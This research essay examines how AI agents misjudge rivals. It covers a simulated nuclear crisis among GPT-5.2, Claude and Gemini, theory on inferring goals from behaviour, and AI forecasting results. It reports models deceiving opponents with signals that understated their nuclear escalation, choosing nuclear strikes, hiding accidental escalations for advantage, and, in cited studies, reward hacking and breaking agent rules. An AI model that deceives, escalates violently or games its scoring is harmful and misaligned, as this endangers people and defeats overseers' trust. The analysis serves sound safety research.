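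GPT-5.2 was the only model that underestimated its opponents' aggression on average. This seems to be because it guessed too low more often, since its underestimates were off by an average of only 135 points, compared with 172 for Claude and 179 for Gemini. GPT-5.2 also played a 40-turn game against itself, in which neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. That game supplied about 80 of its roughly 280 forecasts and was presumably easy to predict, so GPT-5.2 probably predicted the other two models less accurately than the table suggests.

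In the bargaining model, an agent that underestimates its rival's resolve demands too much. But GPT-5.2 mostly held back in open-ended games, even though it expected its opponents to hold back too, and it lost all four of its games against other models. In its written reasoning, it often gave avoiding nuclear escalation as a goal in itself. Payne suggests that training on human preferences may have taught it to avoid escalation, although he cannot show this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, two agents that both expect a rival to give way could act differently, with one pressing its advantage and the other seeing no need to act.

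### When restraint looked like weakness

When GPT-5.2 faced a deadline, its average action rose from 78 to 200, and it won six of eight games. Its opponents had seen it hold back, and in several games they forecast further restraint immediately before it attacked.

| Who made the forecast | Turn | Forecast of GPT-5.2's action | What GPT-5.2 chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 11 of 12 | Nuclear demonstration (250) | Strategic nuclear threat (850) |
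| Claude | 15 of 15 | Major conventional operations (80) | Limited nuclear use (450) |
| Gemini | 19 of 20 | Maximum conventional effort (100) | Expanded nuclear campaign (725) |
| Gemini | 5 of 15 | Nuclear threat (350) | Final nuclear warning (950) |

GPT-5.2 won all four games. In the first, Claude was 3.98 points ahead and needed to be five ahead to win outright. GPT-5.2 had not carried out a nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that "their resolve may be cracking". In the second, Claude noted that GPT-5.2's actions had matched its signals for five turns in a row, and saw no reason for GPT-5.2 to change tactics.

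Gemini came closer to predicting the attack on turn 5. Beforehand, it observed that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but it still forecast only another threat. In the 20-turn game, it dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings as a bluff. GPT-5.2 had announced one nuclear action on turn 18 and then done something much milder, so its statements had become an unreliable sign of what it would do.

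GPT-5.2's opponents mistakenly treated its resolve as a fixed trait, but a deadline can change how an agent weighs the prize against the losses from fighting. On the last turn of the contest over minerals, GPT-5.2 reasoned that it was behind, that it would have no later chance to recover, and that it would certainly lose unless it used nuclear weapons. Holding back had kept other options open earlier, so five turns of restraint were good evidence of what GPT-5.2 would do in the middle of a game but poor evidence of what it would do at the end. Its opponents also knew about the deadline and could have allowed for it.

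These are cases that went wrong, so it is hard to judge from them how common the error is. Forecasts that missed an attack by 200 points or more were rare overall, and Claude made about 11 in 190 forecasts. But a single attack could decide a game, so high average accuracy gave little protection. The role of deadlines is also uncertain, because Payne did not run the same scenario with and without one, and the scenarios with deadlines also described higher stakes, in one case the survival of the government. The attack on turn 5 came ten turns before the deadline, in a scenario where both sides were told that whoever hesitated faced annihilation.

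The prompts may also have encouraged the models to see restraint as weakness. The alliance scenario said that backing down would be interpreted as "strategic weakness", and the two scenarios about a rising power warned that doing so would invite challenges around the world. A model that reasoned this way about its opponent may have been following its instructions.

Threats did little to correct mistaken views of resolve. Payne counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the opponent became less aggressive on the next turn after only 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 and Claude 34, and their threats succeeded at nearly the same rate. This is roughly what Fearon's argument would predict for threats that any side can make whether or not it means to act. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison to turns without threats.

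Belief in an opponent's resolve did not bring peace either. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side considered the other highly credible, yet they reached nuclear use on turn 4 and the game was over by turn 7. Payne suggests that mutual credibility can speed up a conflict. But there was only one such game, and the players had no way to share the territory, so the rules could equally explain the result.

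### When deception looked like incompetence

Claude deceived its opponents selectively. Its actions below 200 on the scale, none of which involved using nuclear weapons, matched its public signals 84% of the time. It went further than it had announced 70% of the time between 200 and 500, and 60% of the time above 500. An opponent that learned to trust Claude in a minor confrontation would therefore be badly misled in a serious one. Payne thinks this was deliberate, and Claude sometimes explained in its private reasoning why it was going well beyond the action it had forecast for its opponent.

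GPT-5.2 noticed the mismatch between Claude's signals and its actions but attributed it to "poor self-calibration". It wrote that Claude either failed to anticipate how others would interpret its choices or could not control its own escalation. GPT-5.2 later lost the game decisively.

Payne calls this projection, meaning that GPT-5.2 attributed its own way of reasoning to its opponent. GPT-5.2 tried to match its actions to its signals. If it assumed that Claude was trying to do the same, it could only interpret Claude's repeated failure as incompetence. GPT-5.2 therefore projected its own goal onto Claude, and could recognise that Claude behaved differently but not that Claude might have a different goal.

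The two explanations call for different responses. If a rival escalates by mistake, an agent can reasonably hold back, make its own intentions clear and give the rival time to regain control. If the rival escalates on purpose and expects the agent to hold back, the same response will encourage it. An agent that mistakes deliberate escalation for an accident will also underestimate how much harm the rival is willing to accept.

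Claude may have made a similar mistake about GPT-5.2. It wrote that GPT-5.2 undermined its own threats by repeatedly backing down, and attributed this to poor self-awareness. Payne presents this as a shrewd diagnosis, but GPT-5.2's private reasoning showed that it was often trying to avoid a nuclear exchange, even if that meant losing ground. Claude seems to have assumed that GPT-5.2 wanted to make credible threats and was bad at it. This assumption worked well enough while GPT-5.2 stayed passive, since Claude could exploit a timid opponent in the same way as an incompetent one.

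These readings come from a few quotations, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what produced its choice. Behaviour alone would often fit either explanation. Still, projection could be a particular risk between AI systems with different training, because each may treat its own priorities as the default and not consider others.

Some of the apparent insight into opponents came from the prompts. Payne cites GPT-5.2's description of Gemini as prone to "erratic, dramatic gestures" and "dangerously high risk tolerance" as one of several remarkably perceptive assessments. But in the briefing for GPT-5.2's side, Payne had already described the opposing leader as erratic and prone to dramatic gestures, and had rated his risk tolerance as "dangerously high". GPT-5.2 wrote its assessment on the third turn, when it had seen little of Gemini's play, so it was at least partly describing the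 character in the briefing.

The roles do not fully explain the models' behavior, because the models played both leaders and kept much of their own style in each. But each model played only 14 games, and three games against a particular opponent are too few to establish a stable character. Newer models have since replaced all three, as Payne expected, so his results are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes models can make than of how often current models make them.

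### Accidents that looked deliberate

Payne also built accidents into the simulation. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the computer would replace it with an action one to three steps more extreme. Only the model whose action was replaced knew it was an accident. Accidents happened on 46 turns and affected 18 of the 21 games.

They produced some of the most extreme outcomes. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and only Gemini chose it on purpose. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but it had chosen the less extreme actions of 725 and 950, and accidents did the rest. (Some of the paper's footnotes describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen all-out war, which the main text corrects.)

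Gemini would have been badly wrong about GPT-5.2 even without these accidents. Its forecasts were 625 and 600 points below what GPT-5.2 had chosen, and the accidents increased the gaps to 900 and 650. But accidents may have made all three models look more prone to underestimating their opponents than they were. If Payne compared the forecasts with the actions that took effect, every accident counted as aggression the other side had failed to foresee.

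The prompts invited models to consider telling their opponent when an escalation had been an accident, but none ever did. Several saw an advantage in keeping quiet, and Gemini planned to exploit appearing more reckless than it was. Opponents treated accidental escalations as deliberate. Payne compares this to the well-known human error of explaining other people's actions by their character and overlooking their circumstances.

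An opponent that assumed Claude had meant to escalate would usually have been right, because Claude often chose to escalate further than it had signaled at nuclear levels, and accidents were fairly rare. Admitting an accident might not have changed the opponent's mind, because a model that had escalated on purpose could just as easily have claimed the same thing.

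## The limits of inferring a different mind from its behaviour

An agent that has watched a rival for years may still not know how much the rival would endure before giving way, because two rivals with different resolve can behave identically in every past dispute and differently in the next one. Some of the models that misjudged their opponents in games reasoned poorly or saw only a short record, but even a perfect reasoner with unlimited observations can make this mistake.

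If two explanations of an agent predict exactly the same behaviour, no amount of observed behaviour can tell them apart. This is a problem of identifiability. In the bargaining model, for example, B accepts any share of at least p_B − c_B, so A can infer from B's answers to offers only the difference between B's estimated chance of winning and its cost of fighting. A rival with an estimate of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1 holds out for 0.4 of the prize, and so does one with an estimate of 0.7 and a cost of 0.3. If B then learns that its real chance is 0.4, the first kind of rival will settle for 0.3 and the second for 0.1. If A assumes that B is the second kind and offers 0.2, B may fight, even though A's theory of B correctly predicted every earlier answer.

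### A responder with two possible motives

Clifton (2021), in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, uses the ultimatum game as an example. A proposer offers a responder a share of a pot of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the pot that way, and if it refuses, neither gets anything. A responder that cared only about the money on offer would accept any positive amount, but people often reject low offers.

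Clifton considers two reasons why a responder might do this. It may dislike unfair treatment enough to give up money to avoid it. Or it may expect to meet the same proposer again, or someone who is watching, and refuse now to get better offers later. He counts any share below 0.4 as unfair. If the responder accepts an unfair share s, it gets s − F, where F is its dislike of unfairness. If it refuses, it gets I, the value it expects from a tough reputation. It therefore accepts an unfair share only if

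s > F + I.

Past games reveal the sum of F and I, but not how much each contributes. Clifton compares two explanations with the same sum.

| Explanation of the refusals | F | I | Accepts offers above, in ordinary games | Accepts offers above, in a final game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly fairness | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Mostly reputation | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Suppose a proposer meets this responder in a game that both know is the last. Reputation no longer matters, so only F counts. The responder will accept an offer just over 0.15 under either explanation, which leaves the proposer with about 0.85. An offer just over 0.05 leaves the proposer with about 0.95, but only if the reputation explanation is true. If the proposer gives that explanation a probability of q, the lower offer is worth about 0.95q on average. It beats the higher offer when q is above 0.85/0.95, or about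 89.5%.

A proposer that puts q at 90% values the low offer at 0.855 and therefore makes it. If the responder actually cares mostly about fairness, it refuses and both get nothing. A proposer that puts q at 50% values the low offer at only 0.475, so it makes a safer offer instead.

Watching more ordinary games would not change either proposer's beliefs. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation, and here both explanations give every observation the same probability. A proposer that starts out 90% confident in one of them will still be 90% confident after a million games.

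The 90% figure may still be right. If nine in ten responders care mostly about reputation, the low offer is a good gamble, even though it will occasionally be refused. If only half do, the proposer averages 0.475 when it could have had 0.85. The proposer would discover this after a few dozen final games with different responders, but an AI system in a major conflict may get only one chance.

Clifton acknowledges that he chose the prior to produce a bad outcome, and a proposer must be very confident to make this mistake. But the required confidence is so high only because a refusal destroys the whole pot. A fight usually leaves something for the winner, so the proposer has less to lose from a risky demand. When A was unsure whether fighting would reduce B's payoff by 0.1 or 0.3, it made the risky demand as soon as it thought the larger reduction was more than 50% likely.

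### Evidence of a different kind

A single offer of 0.1 in a final game would show which explanation is true, because a responder that cares mostly about reputation would accept it and one that cares mostly about fairness would reject it. The proposer therefore needs to observe the responder in different circumstances, rather than more often in the same ones.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general version of this point. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what rewards an agent is pursuing from what it does. They assume that the observer knows how the environment works and how likely the agent is to take each action in each situation. They also assume that the agent chooses well but with some randomness, so that it takes better actions more often. The observer still cannot recover the rewards. It can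 assign any long-term value v(s) it likes to each situation s, and the following reward for taking action a will explain the behaviour perfectly:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, λ measures how random its choices are, γ is the weight it gives to the future, and E[v(s′)] is the average value of the next situation. With ten situations and three actions in each, there are 30 unknown rewards. The three probabilities in each situation must add up to one, so the agent's behaviour supplies only 20 independent facts about the rewards and leaves ten of them free.

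The observer cannot tell whether an agent likes an action or likes where the action leads, which is also the difference between F and I. Cao and colleagues show that the observer can recover the rewards, up to a constant, if it sees the same agent act with two different weights on the future, or in two sufficiently different environments. Clifton's final game is like an environment in which the weight on the future is zero. Amin and Singh (2016) found in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who can put the agent in any environment needs only a few of them. A developer may be able to do this with its own system, but a rival usually cannot, and the circumstances the rival most wants to know about, such as a fight to the finish, are the hardest to stage.

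These results assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption, and then even observing the agent in unlimited environments may not be enough to identify its goal. The paper treats behaviour as the product of a goal and a planner, which turns the goal into actions, well or badly. Any goal can explain any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. An agent that keeps escalating may want to win and plan well, or it may want to lose and plan so badly that it does the opposite of what it should.

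The same behaviour could come from an agent that pursues a goal well or from one that pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible. The second explanation is implausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simpler explanations cannot rule it out, because reversing both the goal and the planner (the process that turns a goal into actions) adds almost nothing to the length of the description. An observer therefore needs some assumption about how rational the agent is, and cannot get it from behaviour alone.

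It seems reasonable to assume that trained AI systems are fairly competent, since developers discard systems that reliably do the opposite of what would help them. This assumption rules out absurd explanations of a system's behaviour but leaves some plausible ones. For example, a rival that goes further than it announced may have meant to, or may have lost control of the escalation. In Payne's crisis simulation, GPT-5.2 chose the second explanation for Claude's behaviour, apparently by projecting its own aims onto Claude.

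The rival's beliefs are a further unknown. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an observer who knows an agent's goal can extract the agent's picture of the world from its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from behaviour and a known picture of the world. An AI system facing an unfamiliar rival may know neither the rival's goal nor its picture of the world, so it may be unable to tell whether the rival stands firm because it wants the prize badly or because it expects to win.

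### Rivals that hide what they want

Rivals also have reasons to disguise their resolve. Suppose a responder with an F of 0.05 receives the test offer of 0.1. By refusing, it gives up a gain of 0.05. But if its refusal convinces the next proposer that F is 0.15, that proposer will offer just over 0.15 instead of just over 0.05. The responder then gains an extra 0.1, so one later game is enough to make up for the loss. The test therefore works only if the responder is sure that nobody it will deal with later can learn the result. Clifton points out that his reputation explanation already describes a responder that accepts a loss to look more resolved than it is.

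Engineers have worked out how a decision maker can systematically hide its strategy from an observer. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers a decision maker, such as a radar, that knows an adversary is trying to reconstruct its strategy and deliberately chooses somewhat worse responses to make that reconstruction poor. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), the agent can set the amount of concealment anywhere from 0, where it behaves normally, to 1, where its true goal only just remains among those that could explain its behaviour. The 2022 paper leaves open what happens when the adversary knows that the radar is hiding something. Two capable AI systems would probably both know about the concealment, and the observer could then at least become less confident in its inferences.

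The observer also has more to be uncertain about when the rival is strategic. To interpret a refusal as an attempt to build a reputation, A has to model B's beliefs about how others will react to the refusal, and those others may be modelling B in turn. If there are two plausible accounts at each of three levels of this modelling, A has eight combinations to consider, and at ten levels it has 1,024. Many of these combinations will predict the same behaviour. Clifton warns that an agent that cannot consider them all may put too much weight on one that is far from the truth. He suggests that developers choose their systems' priors about other agents carefully and make sure the systems can reason over many explanations at once.

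In some contests, two rational players may never learn to predict each other, however long they play. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, prove this for games like matching pennies, in which one player wins if both make the same choice and the other wins if they differ. A cyberattack can have the same structure, for example when A attacks one of two servers each day and B defends one. If A's prediction about B makes one server the better target, and B predicts A well, B will foresee the attack and defend that server, which makes A's prediction wrong.

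Both players could predict each other well only if at least one of them chose at random. But a rational player does that only when its options are exactly equal in value, which almost never happens when neither side knows precisely how much the other values each outcome. Foster and Young show that, if this uncertainty is small enough, at least one player will almost certainly never learn to predict the other, whatever learning method it uses. An earlier theorem by Kalai and Lehrer implies that players do learn if they initially assign some probability, however small, to the strategy their opponent is actually using. Nachbar replied that plausible priors that meet this condition are hard to find in games like these.

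Foster and Young's result applies most directly to contests in which one side gains by surprising the other. It is therefore more relevant to how a fight would go than to which offers B would accept, since B usually wants A to know the smallest offer B would accept, or to overestimate it. An outsider may also find regular patterns in long-run averages even when the players cannot predict each other's next move.

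Some mistaken beliefs survive because nobody tests them. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes equilibria in which each player is right about everything it observes but may be wrong about how the other would respond to moves it never makes. If A believes that B would fight over any demand above half the prize, A never demands more and never finds out that B would have conceded. If A instead believes that B would concede almost everything, A makes a large demand and learns from B's refusal that it was wrong. Over many small disputes, the errors that last will therefore tend to be cautious ones, which overestimate B's willingness to fight. But if the first real test of A's belief is a war, A will discover any overconfidence too late to avoid it.

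### Predicting an agent when circumstances change

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how far an observer can predict an AI system's decisions in an environment where the observer has never seen the system act. They call the system weakly predictable if the observer can provably rule out at least one of its possible decisions there, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

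In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each one works for its usual patients. It then has to treat patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a fixed level. Under one possible set of beliefs about the body, the AI expects the first treatment to succeed in 20% of these patients and the second in 80%. Under another, it expects 80% for the first and 40% for the second. Both sets of beliefs fit everything the observer has seen, so the observer cannot predict which treatment the AI will choose.

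Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule a decision out. In its simplest form, someone fixes a condition that used to hold in a proportion q of cases, whichever decision the agent took. In those cases the observer saw how well each decision did. In the rest, it must allow for the possibility that the decision with the better record would always have failed under the new condition, and the other would always have succeeded. It can therefore rule out the worse decision only if

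q × (difference in average success) > 1 − q.

Average success lies between 0 and 1, so the difference cannot be more than 1, and the observer can rule something out only if q is above one half. In the medical example q is 0.4, so the observer can rule out nothing. If q were 0.9, a difference of about 11 percentage points would be enough.

Suppose A has watched B in many disputes, including some in which B lacked outside support, and now plans to cut off that support. Even if B always gave way without support, A cannot prove that B will give way this time. B may have lacked support mainly in disputes over small prizes, and may believe that conceding was sensible because the prizes were small. Bellot and colleagues prove that if B also knows its circumstances have changed, but A has no idea how, A cannot rule out any response from B, however much of its behaviour A has seen.

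The theorems rest on assumptions that mostly favour the observer:

- The system behaves as if it had a consistent model of causes and effects.
- It takes whichever decision that model rates highest.
- Its model is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watched it.
- The observer can see how good each outcome was by the system's own standards.

Bellot and colleagues keep the first assumption throughout. They relax the second and third, but the predictions are then weaker, and the observer must know roughly how far the system departs from those assumptions. They also relax the fourth, which is the hardest to accept in a conflict because how much B values each outcome is a large part of what A is trying to find out. An observer that sees only a proxy for the system's goal can still narrow down the system's preferences if it knows that the proxy and the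 goal usually agree, but it learns nothing about those preferences if it knows nothing about how the two are related.

However, these results concern what an observer can prove, and a good forecast requires much less than proof. A might be unable to rule out an attack and still be right to give it a probability of 2%. A can also narrow the possibilities by observing B in several environments, or by knowing something about how B's model connects causes and effects. But when observations can't narrow them further, A's forecast has to rest on its prior.

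### Reasoning from oneself

An AI system's knowledge of itself may be a good source for that prior. Two systems trained on much the same text by much the same methods could think in similar ways. In the ultimatum game, a proposer that knew it refused offers because it disliked unfairness could reasonably expect the same of a similar responder, and would make the safe offer.

Language models resemble one another in the errors they make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Spiro (2026), in *The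 Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. That figure probably exaggerates the resemblance, because the errors are measured against the same outcomes. Two forecasters that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any insight.

There is also a theoretical argument that AI systems would become more alike as they advance. For any situation and set of goals, some action is best, and better reasoners find it more often. Since all reasoners face the same world, their methods should converge as they improve. Each system could then predict another by working out what it would do in the other's place. If this is right, highly capable systems would understand each other much better than humans understand them.

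The argument is most convincing for questions that have one right answer and for systems with the same evidence. It doesn't cover how a system would learn another's goals, because it takes them as given. Suppose A and B reason identically, both know that A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and fighting would destroy equipment worth 10 to each. A values the prize at 50, so fighting costs it 0.2 of the prize's value. B values the prize at 100, so fighting costs it only 0.1. B would let A take up to 0.7 of the prize, but if A assumes that B is like itself, it will put that limit at 0.8. If A then demands 0.8, B will fight, and A's expected payoff will be 0.4 of the prize's value. In this example, the less resolved side demands too much because it assumes its rival is equally reluctant to fight.

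Current models also seem to differ most in whether they break rules when acting as agents, which is the kind of behaviour that matters here. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how nine models behaved across a range of situations, running three of them both with and without extra reasoning, and tested how well the average behaviour of the other models predicted each one. The correlation averaged 0.53. It was 0.89 for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, so a model could use the behaviour of other models to predict when a rival would cheat in this way. But the correlations were −0.09 and 0.38 in two tests of whether models acting as agents broke the rules they had been given. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that the share of predictable variation in behaviour that was specific to the individual model ranged from 4% to 97% across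 tests.

A model that predicts a rival's behaviour from its own must also know what it would do itself. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions of their own behaviour were almost unrelated to what they did, with a correlation of 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but they did about as well (0.28) when asked about capable AI agents in general. They also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. A system considering whether it would attack in its rival's position might therefore be too ready to conclude that it would not.

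A system could run a copy of itself in the rival's position instead of relying on its own account of what it would do there, but it would have to reconstruct that position accurately. When Blandfort and Pawar observed models in invented scenarios similar to the real tests, the results predicted the same models' behaviour on those tests with a correlation of only 0.14.

Even identical models can disagree about who would win. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, models facing copies of themselves still expected to win on average. Both copies tended to favour their own side, and because they were on opposite sides, this shared bias pushed their estimates apart.

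## Whether more capable agents would correct their own overconfidence

An agent that overestimates its chances of winning will keep losing contests it expected to win. It should eventually notice, and a more capable agent should notice sooner. If so, the overconfidence of current models would be weak evidence about agents that could start a serious war, because those agents would have corrected their overconfidence long before they became that capable.

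In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Hua called overconfidence in the first very powerful AI systems a neglected danger. He mainly feared that such systems would build technology they wrongly believed to be safe, but the replies also apply to an agent that is overconfident about a fight. One commenter answered that any AI capable enough to be frightening would notice its overconfidence after a few bad experiences and learn to correct for it. For this to be true in general, a dangerous agent must have learned from many mistakes, its overconfidence must be easy to notice, and correcting it must take little effort.

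### Noticing the error and correcting it

A large error is easy to notice. If an agent gives itself an 80% chance of success on each of 20 tasks, and its estimates are right, it will complete ten or fewer only about once in 400 times. Small errors take much longer to detect. An agent that expects to win 54% of its contests, but really wins half, would need about 600 results to tell the shortfall from bad luck. Yet when fighting would lose each side 2% of the prize's value, any overestimate above four points rules out a settlement with a rival whose estimate is correct.

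Correcting a large error also looks easy. An agent that wins half of the contests it gives itself an 80% chance of winning can start estimating 50% instead. Kaddour and colleagues adjusted GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates in much the same way from outside the model and almost eliminated its calibration error. A second commenter on Hua's post expected the first dangerous agents to notice their overconfidence but doubted that they could fix it without making their other abilities worse. That worry is reasonable for retraining, but an agent can adjust its final estimates without changing the rest of its reasoning.

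An agent that corrects its overconfidence by lowering every estimate equally assumes that its error is similar everywhere. Suppose it overrates its chances by 20 percentage points in cyberattacks, judges them correctly in negotiations, and faces both equally often. Its average error is 10 points. If it lowers every estimate by 10 points, its average error falls to zero, but it still overrates its chances in cyberattacks by 10 points and now underrates them in negotiations by 10. To do better, it would have to test itself on past cases of each kind and correct each kind separately, which it can do only where there are past cases.

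The premise about learning from mistakes is also doubtful. The second commenter pointed out that the most successful people are mostly not the best calibrated, because effort spent on other skills helps them more. Some of this may be a selection effect, since people who took foolish risks and won are easier to see than those who lost. But the Russian leaders of 1904 ran an empire and still badly misjudged Japan, so an agent can be capable of starting a major war and still be poorly calibrated about it. Barkan and colleagues' job experiment showed that current AI agents do not reliably learn from failure either.

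More capable agents may be better at correcting their own overconfidence. The second commenter replies that if acting first brings a large advantage, people should worry about the least capable system that could do serious harm, whatever its successors would be like, because that system could start a war before it has had enough experience to become well calibrated.

Another comment on Hua's post was that people often call someone overconfident when they only mean that the person is wrong. The distinction matters for conflict because a war depends on one estimate about one rival. An agent could be well calibrated across thousands of tasks and still be wrong about that rival, and lowering its confidence in general would not reliably fix the mistake. The argument for self-correction is therefore strong for general overconfidence, which shows up in almost everything an agent does, but much weaker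 for overconfidence about things the agent rarely or never gets to check.

### What the forecasting results show

The best evidence that AI systems can learn to give good probabilities comes from forecasting tournaments, where entrants estimate the chances of future events. AI entrants have improved quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus. In the spring of 2026, a system from the company Preseen came third, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with Preseen.

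On 5 September 2026 an AI won the cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, which also cautions that the cup's entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI systems could overtake its general community by April, but its selected professional forecasters only by mid-2027. In the spring the professionals still beat the bots, although *FutureEval Spring Results* found that two bots had slightly outscored one of the professionals, possibly by luck.

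ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. It originally used the Brier score, which is the average over all questions of the squared penalty that Damani and colleagues added to their model's reward. Lower scores are better. In October 2025 GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed.

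Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the AI systems are catching up with a past result rather than with people forecasting now. The company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. It weakens the claim of parity more than the claim of progress, since the AI systems' own scores have improved.

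An agent can also have a good Brier score and still be substantially overconfident. If the events it rates at 90% happen only 80% of the time, its overconfidence adds just 0.01 to its score, the square of the ten-point error. GPT-4.5's deficit of 0.02 could therefore come entirely from estimates that were typically off by 14 points, or entirely from being worse at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. In bargaining, if each side would lose 0.05 of the prize by fighting, a ten-point error is enough to eliminate the whole bargaining range. Telling the Future describes AI forecasters, like human ones, as still sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

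The questions are mostly about public events. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes some from prediction markets and generates others from databases such as ACLED, which records armed conflicts, and Yahoo! Finance. The latest Metaculus Cup asked about the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centre construction. Its questions run for about four months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons.

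Much of the AI systems' advantage on such questions comes from how much they can read. Preseen's system interpreted election results published in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. Before a war with another AI system, the most important facts would be ones the rival keeps secret, and reading more would not help much with those.

AI forecasters also have help that an agent planning a secret attack would lack. For market questions, ForecastBench gives them the current market price, which combines many people's judgements. No market would offer an AI system a price on its chances in a secret attack. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they were given, and none reliably beat it once Dominus allowed for the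 number of tests. The superforecasters did not reliably beat it either, though they were one of the two entries that came close.

Some AI forecasters seem to beat market prices. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and another company, FutureSearch, gained 6% on $100,000 there between June and September. But with so many people trading, some would have done very well by luck, and those are the traders journalists hear about.

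An agent deciding whether to attack also has to answer a conditional question, which is whether it would win if it attacked. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the post. Experts who spoke to the blog's author expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

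Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead an attacker. Suppose 70% of past attackers won, mostly because they chose weak targets. A forecaster who learns only that an attack has taken place should put the attacker's chance of winning at 70%. But an agent considering an attack on a strong rival may have a real chance of 40%, because choosing to attack doesn't make the rival weak. The agent needs to know what its own attack would cause, and it may not be able to learn that from the record of other attacks.

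Hua also worries that being good at forecasting may not make a system well calibrated about its own work. Damani and colleagues' training experiment offers some support, since the calibration their model learned on one kind of question carried over only partly to others. None of the tournament questions is about a system's own chance of beating an opponent.

The tournaments do show how much feedback can help. Developers can give an AI forecaster a snapshot of the information available at some past date, have it predict what happened next, change its instructions and try again. A human can't forget the answer and start over. But this method works because there are thousands of past elections, price movements and court cases to practise on. An AI can't practise predicting wars between advanced AI systems in the same way, because there haven't been any.

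### Being right about everything it has tried

Agents can end up in what Fudenberg and Levine called a self-confirming equilibrium, where their beliefs are right about everything they observe but may be wrong about what they never try. Over many small disputes, the errors that last are mostly cautious ones, but an overconfident belief can also last if settlements keep it from being tested. Suppose A's true chance of beating B is 0.6, but A believes it is 0.75. B estimates the odds correctly, and each side would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. A insists on at least 0.65 of the prize, and B will concede up to 0.7. A demands 0.7, exactly as it would if it knew the true odds, and B accepts. They could settle a thousand disputes this way, with A correctly predicting B's answer every time, without A learning anything about how a war would go.

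Now suppose each side loses only 0.05 by fighting, perhaps because both have better backups. A insists on at least 0.7, B will concede at most 0.65, and they fight. A's error was the same before, but it was harmless because each side would have lost more by fighting.

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* derives a similar lock-in for companies that let AI agents choose their business strategies. Each agent has a catalogue of possible business models, a list of the kinds of consequence it can record, and a model that predicts the consequences of each choice. In every period it chooses a business model to maximise the company's market value, observes the result, and updates its forecasts, but it never observes what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

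The paper proves that the market eventually settles into an approximate self-confirming equilibrium. By then the agents predict the results of their current actions almost perfectly, and each company's strategy is the best one according to its agent's forecasts. But companies may never try some business models that the agents wrongly rated as poor at the start, even if those models are better than the ones in use. The result still holds when the market produces consequences that the agents had no category for.

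Greater capability does not remove the problem in this model, even if the catalogue contains trillions of business models and the agents can plan over any finite horizon, however long. The agents keep experimenting until the expected gain from another trial no longer justifies it. For a war with an equal, the expected gain would rarely justify even a first trial.

A human manager can break the equilibrium by adding a new business model to the catalogue, which makes the agent start exploring again, but the paper finds that managers have little reason to do this when profits are high. A developer whose agent kept winning good settlements would similarly have little reason to pay for expensive tests of whether the agent could win the war it was threatening.

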